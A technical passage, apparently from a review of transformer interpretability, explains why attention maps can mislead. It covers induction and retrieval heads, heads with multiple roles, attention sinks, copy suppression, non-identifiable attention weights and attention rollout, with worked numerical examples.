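The roles described so far come from linguistics or from patterns that are easy to see, but induction heads came from studying the mathematics of very small models. Elhage and colleagues first described them in two-layer transformers without MLPs, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for them in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

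An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" before, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This takes two heads in different layers (treating each word as one token):

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the previous one and copies information about the token there. The vector at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
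2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its keys reflect the preceding token at each position, so the key at "Dursley" matches.
3. The induction head therefore gives "Dursley" a large attention weight.
4. Its value and output matrices turn what it reads there into a higher logit for "Dursley".

A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at "Dursley" has no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous position's key. With this change, one-layer models showed an improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lacked. Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, and they measured it by comparing predictions of the 500th token with those of the 50th.

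The same attention pattern can arise in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2, the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then attends to the token just after that position. The induction head's map would show the same line from "Mrs" to "Dursley" in both cases.

The test for scoring heads used a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. In ordinary text, a head might attend from "Mrs" to "Dursley" because the two often appear together, but random tokens rule this out. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention weight on the tokens that an induction head should attend to, which are those that came right after earlier copies of the current token.

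The prefix-matching score comes entirely from the attention map and covers only half of the definition of an induction head, which must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues measured this second property with a copying score from −1 to 1, calculated from the head's direct effect on the logits. In a 40-layer model, a head that copies text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head that helps with translation scored 0.85 and 0.20, so it looks like the better induction head on the attention map even though it copies much less.

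Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads do not meet the definition of an induction head, but a reader could not tell this from their attention maps.

The evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from models with one to six layers. In those without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their larger models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. Changes in a model's predictions during that period of training also fit this explanation. It gets better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because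 "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the role descriptions more directly, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Redwood's researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much this reduced the damage caused by removing the head. For a previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage, so the name describes its attention almost perfectly. For an induction head, a pattern of exact matches plus attention to the first token avoided about 65%. Including matches on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. The description therefore omits about a quarter of what this head's attention contributes, even in a two-layer model.

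### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that find information in long texts. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model has to answer a question about a sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco.

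Whenever the model generates a token from the needle, the test checks where each head attends most. If this is the same token within the needle, the head gets credit for copying it. With $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied, the retrieval score is

$$\text{Retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A score of 0.9 on a ten-token needle means the head attended most to the right token nine times. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and classed heads that reached 0.1 as retrieval heads. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified. The threshold is low, since a head can pass while missing nine tokens out of ten. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 12 heads were active on every needle, while weaker heads responded only to parts of a needle, such as "eating a sandwich".

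The score does not include what the head adds to the residual stream, so "copying" is an inference. Wu and colleagues tested the heads as a group by masking them. When they masked the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test, and some made up an answer, such as going to the beach. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. This is good evidence that the group matters for retrieval, but it doesn't establish what each head does.

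Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that the copying test is too narrow, because models also need to find passages that they will paraphrase or reason about. Their score adds up the attention from the question to the relevant documents:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in D^*} a_{ij}^h$$

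Here $q$ is the set of positions in the question and $D^*$ the set of positions in the relevant documents. If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token of the text and spreads 0.4 over a relevant passage, its QRscore is 0.4. With the same pattern during generation, the head would get no credit for copying, because its largest weight is on the first token.

Zhang and colleagues compared the top 32 heads under the original score and their own in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and only 8 heads were on both lists. Masking their 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the original 32 did much less damage. This is surprising because the original heads came from needle tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues found theirs with 70 questions about long chat histories. Two reasonable scores for retrieval heads can therefore select mostly different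 heads, and only the masking test showed which set this model depended on more.

Both scores appear in papers from 2026. *From Interpretability to Performance* keeps the copying score and its threshold. *DySCO*, which presents a method for generating text from long inputs, uses the question-based score and describes selecting the top 1–2% of heads as typical. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* extends this score to texts that include images.

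*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies how a model counts characters in a long text, and divides retrieval into two roles. When the model answers directly, a useful head should attend to all the occurrences at once. The score for these "broad" heads is

$$B_h = \frac{M_h \exp(H_h)}{N}$$

where $M_h$ is the head's total attention on the occurrences, $H_h$ is the entropy of how it divides this attention among them, and $N$ is their number. With four occurrences at 0.2 each, $M_h$ is 0.8, $\exp(H_h)$ is 4 and the score is 0.8. With all 0.8 on one of them, $\exp(H_h)$ is 1 and the score falls to 0.2. "Targeted" heads matter when the model reasons step by step. They attend to the occurrence that comes next, and their score separates it from other instances of the same character.

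The validation is also more careful than in earlier work. The researchers set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, since heads in different layers can differ in importance for reasons unrelated to retrieval. They tested broad heads on the final count and targeted heads on the next occurrence, and the results supported both roles.

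### Does a head have one role?

According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), researchers typically choose a task, look for the heads that matter for it, and name those heads after the task or their behaviour. This method can show that a head performs the function in its name, but not that this is its only or main function. For example, the HeadVis researchers found that their line-width head also joined pieces of words and years.

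Attention heads that perform more than one task appear to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) broke down the outputs of every head in GPT-2 small into learned features and examined the ten most important features for each head. For about 90% of the heads, these features were not all closely related, which suggests that each of those heads performs at least two tasks. One example is head 10.2, which copies digits and helps predict the strings of letters and numbers at the end of web addresses. Because features can be misleading, the researchers checked this head without them. They built a dataset for each behaviour and removed the heads in that layer one at a time, which confirmed that head 10.2 had both functions.

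*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Second" after "First", and also completes acronyms. Both behaviours could apply after "the First Limited Corporation", where the continuation could be "Second" or "FLC".

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a head's attention a single label can cover by sorting the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, excluding attention sinks, into a set of operations. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. A different list of operations would give different shares, but this share is low enough that most one-word labels for these heads would probably miss a lot of their attention.

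Translation models show the same mixture. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) finds heads that serve different grammatical relations in different language pairs. Raising the weight on one of these relations to 0.99 improved the translation for some heads. Other heads attended strongly to a relation, but changing that attention did not affect accuracy, so someone reading the map alone would have inferred a role that the test did not support.

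A head can help with one task and lower the correct answer's score in another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines head L11.H4 on several tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. On two tasks that require inferring a rule, the head's direct contribution lowered the correct answer's score. On antonyms, removing the head lowered that score, so it was helping there. The head had little effect on naming capital cities. The researchers also shuffled the value vectors on the rule tasks while keeping the attention weights, and therefore the attention map, fixed. This sharply reduced the negative contribution.

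*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identifies what heads do from their matrices, without choosing inputs. It calculates which tokens a head would promote or suppress for a given token, and compares the results with 20 known relations, such as a country and its capital. Heads often matched several relations. Of the heads with a match, between 20% and 36% suppress at least one relation. On an attention map, this suppression would be easy to mistake for support.

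Researchers can also vary the inputs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies heads that help two language models with ambiguous words, and changes the position and part of speech of the key words. The heads in the model with 410 million parameters were much less sensitive to these changes than those in the model with 14 million. A label based on the original sentences alone would not have shown this difference.

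Head labels that do not come from attention maps need the same tests. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, trained a classifier on head outputs to recognise eight functions, such as retrieval, recalling knowledge and calculation. They masked the most important heads for each function and counted how many answers stayed close to the originals. When they masked the retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 8% of answers stayed close, compared with 85% when they masked the same number of random heads.

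Masking tests supported other labels less well. Llama 3.2 3B preserved 80% of its answers to calculation questions when its "math" heads were masked, but only 70% when random heads were masked. In Llama 3.1 8B, 38% of answers to knowledge-recall questions were preserved when the recall heads were masked, compared with 84% for random heads, so the recall heads do matter for recall. But masking the retrieval heads preserved slightly fewer answers, 33%, so recall is less specific to the recall heads than their label suggests. A comparison with random heads alone would not have shown this.

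### Why heads specialise

All heads in a layer start training with the same structure and differ only in their random initial parameters. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study how they come to differ, in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also carries a signal, and the model has to return that vector. It averages the results of $H$ heads:

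$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{softmax}(Xk_h)^{\top}X$$

The rows of $X$ are the vectors in the sequence, and $k_h$ is the direction that head $h$ learns to detect. In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part that changes sign from one sequence to the next. All heads first learn the constant part, which is the average signal, so they become more alike. They diverge only later, along the part that changes sign. A single direction can't give a high score to both signs, so heads that differ are useful. In a simulation with two heads and vectors of 10,000 numbers, the heads learned the constant part in about one unit of training time and began to separate after about ten units.

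When the signal has more directions, the heads learn the stronger ones first, much as new head behaviours appear in stages in real models. The theory also explains some of the redundancy. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head that detects nothing useful still adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues show that normalising the weights across all heads, which lets some of them switch off, gives the best possible predictions in this setting. But their model is far simpler than a language model, with no MLPs or later layers and, in its standard version, no learned value matrix. It can therefore explain why heads diverge but not why one of them comes to find direct objects.

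Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, shows that many small heads can store more relations between tokens in one layer than a few large heads with the same total key length. This holds even if each token has only one target, whereas the usual explanation for having many heads is that a token may need to attend to several others at once. When the model has more tokens to represent than its vectors have dimensions, their representations overlap, and relations stored in the same head interfere with each other. Dividing the key length among more heads leaves fewer relations in each and reduces the interference. Experiments with one-layer models, including a full transformer block with GPT-2's token vectors, showed the same advantage.

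In this account, a head stores many relations because space is limited, and the relations need not have anything in common. Heads like 10.2 in GPT-2 small, which handles both digits and web addresses, would then be unsurprising. But Adler analyses single layers with a known set of relations, so it is still a guess that real models mix functions for this reason.

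## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution

A head's contribution from a token is the attention weight multiplied by the projected value vector, which sets the contribution's direction and much of its size. An attention map shows only the weight, so it cannot show whether the head raises or lowers the token's logit. Olsson and colleagues found some heads in large models that attend where an induction head would, yet lower the logit of the token they attend to.

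### Contributions to a logit difference

Suppose a decoder has to continue "The Colosseum is in", and the candidates are "Rome" and "Paris". Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector $u$, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. The logit difference therefore depends only on how far the residual stream points along $u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$, the direction that separates the two candidates. For a head at the last position $i$, the direct contribution of position $j$ to the logit difference is

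$$c_j = a_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad e_j = \frac{(v_j W_O) \cdot (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})}{\sigma_i}$$

The value effect $e_j$ is what the head would add to the logit difference if it gave all its attention to position $j$.

The divisor $\sigma_i$ comes from the layer normalisation before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. (Layer normalisation can also subtract a mean and multiply by learned factors, but these steps are linear and can be included in the output vectors.) This size depends partly on what the head added, so researchers usually approximate by fixing $\sigma_i$ at its value from the actual run. All positions in one head share the same divisor, so the approximation cannot change the order or signs of their contributions. It does affect estimates of how far the logit difference would fall without a contribution, because removing the contribution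 also changes $\sigma_i$.

Suppose the head gives 0.8 of its attention to "The", with a value effect of 0.1, and 0.2 to "Colosseum", with a value effect of 2.0. "The" contributes 0.08 and "Colosseum" 0.40, so the position with a quarter of the weight contributes five times as much. Other value effects can go with exactly the same map:

| Value effects of "The" and "Colosseum" | Contribution of "The" | Contribution of "Colosseum" | Head's total |
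|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 and −2.0 | 0.08 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 and −2.0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

If the value effect at "Colosseum" is −2.0, the head shifts the choice towards "Paris". If, in addition, the value effect at "The" is 0.5, the two contributions cancel and the head has no direct effect on the choice.

Even a large contribution can be misleading, because the weights must add up to 1. If both value effects were 2.0, "The" would contribute 1.6 and "Colosseum" 0.4. But the head would add 2.0 wherever it attended, so moving all its attention from "The" to "Colosseum" would not change the total.

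### Measuring the length of what a head adds

Value effects require a choice of two candidate tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that does not. They take the norm, or length, of each contribution before reading it along any direction:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

The norm-based analysis of BERT covered 992 Wikipedia passages, with an average of 122 tokens. In an average head, the standard deviation of the projected value vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. With a spread this modest, an ordinary word that gets four times the weight of another will usually make the larger contribution too. But in the head with the most variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

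Attention weights are most misleading about contribution for the tokens that get the most attention. For BERT's separator marker, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The markers and punctuation dominate many of BERT's layers by weight, but their contributions are generally small when measured by norm.

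Common words also have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore seems to limit the influence of common words through the value vectors.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used norms to extract word alignments from a German–English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest cross-attention weight, or the one with the largest norm, and compared the result with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms, compared with 28.4% for fast_align and 21.0% for GIZA++, two programs built for word alignment. The weight-based result had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between training runs, so the average over all layers is firmer evidence. That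 average was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with norms. Weights did worse partly because the end-of-sentence marker often had a large weight but a short vector.

These figures use the attention at the step where the model takes in the English word. At the step where it predicts that word, the best layer's error rates were much higher, at 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with norms. In both comparisons, norms agree better than weights with human alignments, which makes norms more plausible as explanations. Neither comparison tests whether the translation depends on the German words that the norms pick out.

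Norms also leave out direction. A long vector at a right angle to $u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$ does not affect the choice between the two cities, and vectors that contribute 0.40 and −0.40 can have the same norm. Norms are therefore better for identifying positions that contribute little than for determining what a large contribution does.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator tokens are a well-documented example of attention sinks. Clark and colleagues measured attention in 1,000 Wikipedia segments, most of them 128 tokens long with two separators each. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would get if every token received the same amount.

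More than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators. If separators collected information about a whole passage for other heads to read, that attention should have been spread broadly over the passage. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attending to a separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, for use when a head's usual function does not apply. This fits the behaviour of the direct-object head on words other than nouns.

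They supported the idea with gradients, which measure how much BERT's training loss changes when an attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to separators were very small. As $a_{ij}$ rises, the contribution $a_{ij} e_j$ changes at the rate $e_j$, so a tiny gradient suggests that $e_j$ is short. A gradient could also be small because a long vector happens to have no effect on the loss, but the norms rule this out as the main explanation because they show that the vectors are short.

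In GPT-2, the first token often has the same role. Vig noticed that many heads put all their attention on it and interpreted this as a null pattern, which appears when the text lacks the property that the head responds to. Vig suggested giving models a separate null position for this attention. This might not improve the model, but readers could then tell null attention from attention to the first word.

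A no-op puts a strict condition on the value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, consider a head that gives a sink $s$ at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention and has an output no longer than $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, measured in the same space as the output, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

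The other positions share at most $\varepsilon$ of the attention, so they can cancel at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of what the sink adds. If the sink gets 90% of the attention, the maximum value-vector length $V_{\max}$ is 5, and the output is exactly zero, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.56 long. If the sink gets all the attention, nothing can cancel what it adds, so an exact no-op requires its value vector to be zero.

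Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to return zero for some tokens and copy the rest. The head learned to attend to a sink when it had to return zero, and the length of the sink's value vector approached zero.

A sink with a value vector of zero contributes nothing directly, but it can still affect the output by taking weight from other positions. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9, and the only other position has a weight of 0.1 and a value effect of 2.0. The head adds 0.2 to the logit difference. If someone blocks attention to the sink, the softmax gives all the weight to the other position, and the head adds 2.0, ten times as much.

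### What sinks do

Fesser and colleagues found this pattern in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. For some sinks, setting the value vector to zero had little effect on the model's final representations of the patches. Removing the attention to these sinks was much more disruptive. One would expect this if the head adds nothing by attending to these sinks.

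Other sinks in the same models contribute more. In the large model DINOv2-G, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. In deeper layers, many had value vectors of ordinary length, and the head added nearly the same vector at every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Setting such a sink's value vector to zero changed the final representations substantially, but replacing it with one from a sink in a different image had a much smaller effect. In the heads they tested, most of what these sinks add therefore appears to be the same for every image, much like a fixed bias. They had expected broadcasting to spread information about the image.

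Changes in the architecture also affect the two functions differently. A gate like the one Qiu and colleagues studied lets a head add nothing without needing a sink. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with such a gate, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A designer who counted only the bright columns in the attention maps might conclude that the gate had made the problem worse.

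Researchers have also linked sinks to causal masking, to a few unusually large activations and to saturation of the softmax. These explanations mostly concern how sinks arise, so they could apply to sinks with either function. The broadcasting experiments used vision transformers, and the proportion of sinks with each function may differ in language models.

### Removing sinks from the map

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested what happens when sinks disappear. They studied ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on a benchmark that marks the relevant object with a box. They counted an image token outside the box as a sink if it received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention to the image tokens. In the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where sinks were strongest, about four tokens per image received 66% of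 the attention to the image.

These models also have a sink in the text, often the first token. The image sinks turned out to have keys that point in a similar direction to the key of the text sink, so queries that match one also match the others. To remove the image sinks, the researchers changed only this part of their keys, moving it to the median for the image. The queries and value vectors stayed the same. Four models had strong image sinks and could attend to the whole input in every layer:

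| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Images where the most-attended token is on the object | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.25 → 0.04 | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.34 → 0.05 | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0% → 16% | 97% |

The edit changed the maps completely but changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. Before the edit, someone reading the map of Qwen3-VL-8B would have thought the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the picture, even though it answered most questions correctly.

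The edit returned the freed attention to the text sink, so the object gained none. The object ranked highest in many images because the sinks no longer outranked it. Zhang and colleagues also tried spreading the freed attention over the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the attention to the object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed about the same.

The sinks mattered so little because of their value vectors. In these four models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image, but the vector they added was only 3% to 16% as long as the head's output.

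Gemma-4 models were different. Most of their layers attend only within a limited window, which does not reach from the question to the text sink. The image sinks in these layers have value vectors of ordinary length, and the vector they add to a head's output is at least as long as the whole output, because other contributions partly cancel it. The same edit changed 15% of Gemma-4-12B's answers and did not remove the bright spots from its attention map. A bright spot can therefore have almost no effect on a layer's output in one model and dominate it in another.

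### Attending to a token to make it less likely

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, whose main effect is negative. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends from "and" to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The attention map shows the strong link to "love" but not whether the head raises or lowers that word's logit.

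To check how general this is, McDougall and colleagues used the head's matrices to calculate how it would change the logits if it attended to a single token, ignoring the scaling by layer normalisation. For 84.70% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was one of the ten whose logits fell the most. In ordinary web text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

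The head also tends to attend to tokens that the model is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues made a query from each token's output vector and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the key of the same token.

McDougall and colleagues then tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They split the head's output into the contributions of the attended positions. From each contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages. The parts they kept accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, which is strong evidence that copy suppression is its main function. But the paper does not explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy or how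 strongly.

Copy suppression improves GPT-2's predictions overall, because models often give too much probability to words that have just appeared. McDougall and colleagues think copy suppression also accounts for the negative heads that Olsson and colleagues found. To tell such a head from an induction head, a reader needs to know the sign of the value effect, which neither the attention weight nor the norm includes.

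### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when an input is long enough, many different sets of attention weights give exactly the same output, even if the value vectors are known. They describe such weights as not identifiable.

Let $T$ be the matrix of projected value vectors, with one row for each of $n$ positions. If $a$ is a row of the attention map, the head's output at that position is $aT$. Each projected value vector comes from a value vector of only $d_v$ numbers, so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are combinations of others. There are then nonzero vectors $b$ with $bT = 0$, and adding one to the weights does not change the output:

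$$(a + b)\,T = aT + bT = aT$$

The new weights must also be ones that a softmax can produce, so they must sum to 1 and be positive. The sum stays at 1 only if the entries of $b$ add up to zero. This is one more linear condition, so the possible choices of $b$ form a space of at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. Adding a small enough multiple of $b$ keeps the weights positive, because the original softmax weights are all greater than zero.

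The smallest case has three positions and value vectors of one number each, here 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1. The entries of $b = (1, -2, 1)$ sum to zero, and so do their products with the values. Adding $0.2b$ to the weights changes them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the middle position goes from the largest weight to the smallest, but the output is still 1.

The contributions also change, from 0, 0.6 and 0.4 with the original weights to 0, 0.2 and 0.8 with the new ones. Later parts of the model receive only the total, which is 1 in both cases, so they would behave identically.

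In BERT, where $d_v$ is 64, an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent directions in which the weights could change without changing the head's output. In GPT-2 small, the last position of a full 1,024-token input has at least 959. Earlier positions in a decoder have fewer tokens to attend to, so the weights for the first 65 positions can be unique. The possible changes are smaller when one position receives nearly all the attention, because the other weights cannot fall much further.

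The problem is inferring importance from the weights, not the accuracy of the map. If the output would be the same with a much smaller weight on the middle position, the large weight there is poor evidence that the output depended on that position. Researchers have studied the same problem by swapping the attention weights in trained classifiers.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. The scores before the softmax are computed from queries and keys of $d_k$ numbers each, so the full table of scores has rank at most $d_k$, usually 64. Brunner and colleagues did not account for this limit in their derivation. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder on film reviews, took a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed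 1,000 alternative attention maps for each. Every map would have needed a score table of rank above 64.

The objection is sound, but it does not show that the weights are unique. Randomly chosen alternatives will hardly ever have a low rank, even if the head could produce some alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights can still be non-unique. Their most direct remedy is to make the value vectors longer. When these vectors had 512 numbers instead of 64, the weights in their model were unique for inputs of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy on ten text classification datasets was mostly similar or better.

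### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call what remains effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the projection of $a$ onto the space of all vectors $b$ with $bT = 0$. To compute effective attention, Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, use a singular value decomposition of the value matrix to find the directions that the matrix maps to zero, then subtract the part of each row of weights that lies along them. In the example with values of 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

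In BERT, effective attention differs considerably from raw attention. Brunner and colleagues found that it lacks raw attention's peak on separators in the middle layers. Sun and Marasović used a classifier to sort both kinds of attention map by visual pattern, in BERT models trained further on five language tasks. One task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the share of maps with only vertical stripes, which usually come from attention to markers, fell from 27.9% with raw attention to 11.5% with effective attention. The share with blocks of attention within a sentence rose from 4.5% to 32.6%.

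The start marker's effective attention was about as high as its ordinary attention, but Kobayashi and colleagues, using norms, found that its contributions were small. The two methods can give different results because effective attention removes only what cancels exactly. A separator with a very short value vector still adds something, so its full weight can remain. With 64 tokens or fewer, usually nothing cancels exactly in BERT, so effective attention is the same as ordinary attention. Norms don't depend on length in this way, so they are the better choice for short sentences.

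Any two sets of attention weights that give the same head output have the same effective attention. This is the purpose of the method, but it means that effective attention does not show where the head attended. In the three-position example, its entries are proportional to the values. Entries can also be negative or greater than 1, so they are not shares of a total.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, try to fix this with "efficient attention". They are concerned with explanations of the form "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different", which fail when many sets of weights give the same prediction. Efficient attention removes only those vectors $b$ whose entries also add up to zero, so the remaining weights still add up to 1. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, which would make them a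 probability distribution, but this claim is false. With values of 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The output is still 0.03, but a reader cannot interpret −0.15 as a share of attention.

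## Why positions and layers in a map do not show where information came from

From the second layer on, attention heads process vectors that already contain information from several positions. If a fifth-layer map links "it" to "animal", the link is between two positions, and the label "animal" identifies only the input word at one of them.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. For each position $j$ and layer $l$, they calculated how strongly the vector there responds to a small change in each input token $i$, and turned the responses into shares:

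$$c_{ij}^{\,l} = \frac{\lVert \partial x_j^{l} / \partial x_i^{0} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial x_j^{l} / \partial x_k^{0} \rVert}$$

The original token's median share of the influence on its position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token under 2%. The original token usually still had the most influence, but in the last two layers another token had more at 30% of positions.

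A learned linear transformation still matched 93% of the last-layer vectors to the right token in the same input, so labelling a position with its word is less arbitrary than it seems from the shares. But a head can use other information from a vector even when the vector contains clear traces of "animal".

### A three-token example

Suppose a small model keeps three numbers at each position. The first is the token, and the second and third are reserved for the outputs of the first and second layers. The tokens are 4, 7 and 2. Each layer has one attention head and no MLP, and where each head attends depends only on position.

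In the first layer, position 2 gives all its attention to position 1, while positions 1 and 3 attend to themselves. The head copies the first number at the attended position into the second space of the position attending to it. In the second layer, position 3 gives all its attention to position 2, and the head copies the second number at position 2 into the third space of position 3.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
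|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0) | (7, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (4, 4, 0) | (7, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| After layer 2 | | | (2, 2, 4) |

If the output is the third number at position 3, it is 4, which came from token 1. Changing token 2 from 7 to 100 would not change the output. But the second-layer map gives position 2 a weight of 1, so someone who reads only that map would conclude that the output came from token 2. Induction heads rely on similar copying, since their keys use information that an earlier head copied from the preceding token.

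Looking at both maps helps a little, because the first one shows that position 2 attended to position 1. But if the second head instead copied the first number at position 2, the output would be 7, from token 2, and both maps would stay the same. No calculation that uses only the maps can tell these two models apart.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

The best-known methods for combining the maps of all layers come from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average the heads in each layer and add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream. If $W_l$ is the averaged map of layer $l$, the adjusted map is

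$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted maps together, from the first layer up:

$$\tilde{A}_1 = A_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

This is the same as multiplying the weights along each path from a position back to an input token, then adding the products for all paths to that token. In the three-token example, position 3 has a weight of 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on position 2. The weight on position 2 is split equally between tokens 1 and 2, so they get 0.25 each and token 3 gets 0.5. Token 1 now gets some credit, but no more than token 2, and token 3 gets the most although the output does not depend on its value.

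Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. The score of input token $k$ for position $i$ is the largest amount that could flow between them:

$$F_{ik} = \max_f \sum_m f_{im}, \qquad 0 \le f_e \le A_e$$

Here $f_{im}$ is the flow from position $i$ to position $m$ in the layer below, and $A_e$ is the capacity of pipe $e$. Whatever flows into an intermediate position must flow out, and a single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, each of the three tokens gets 0.5.

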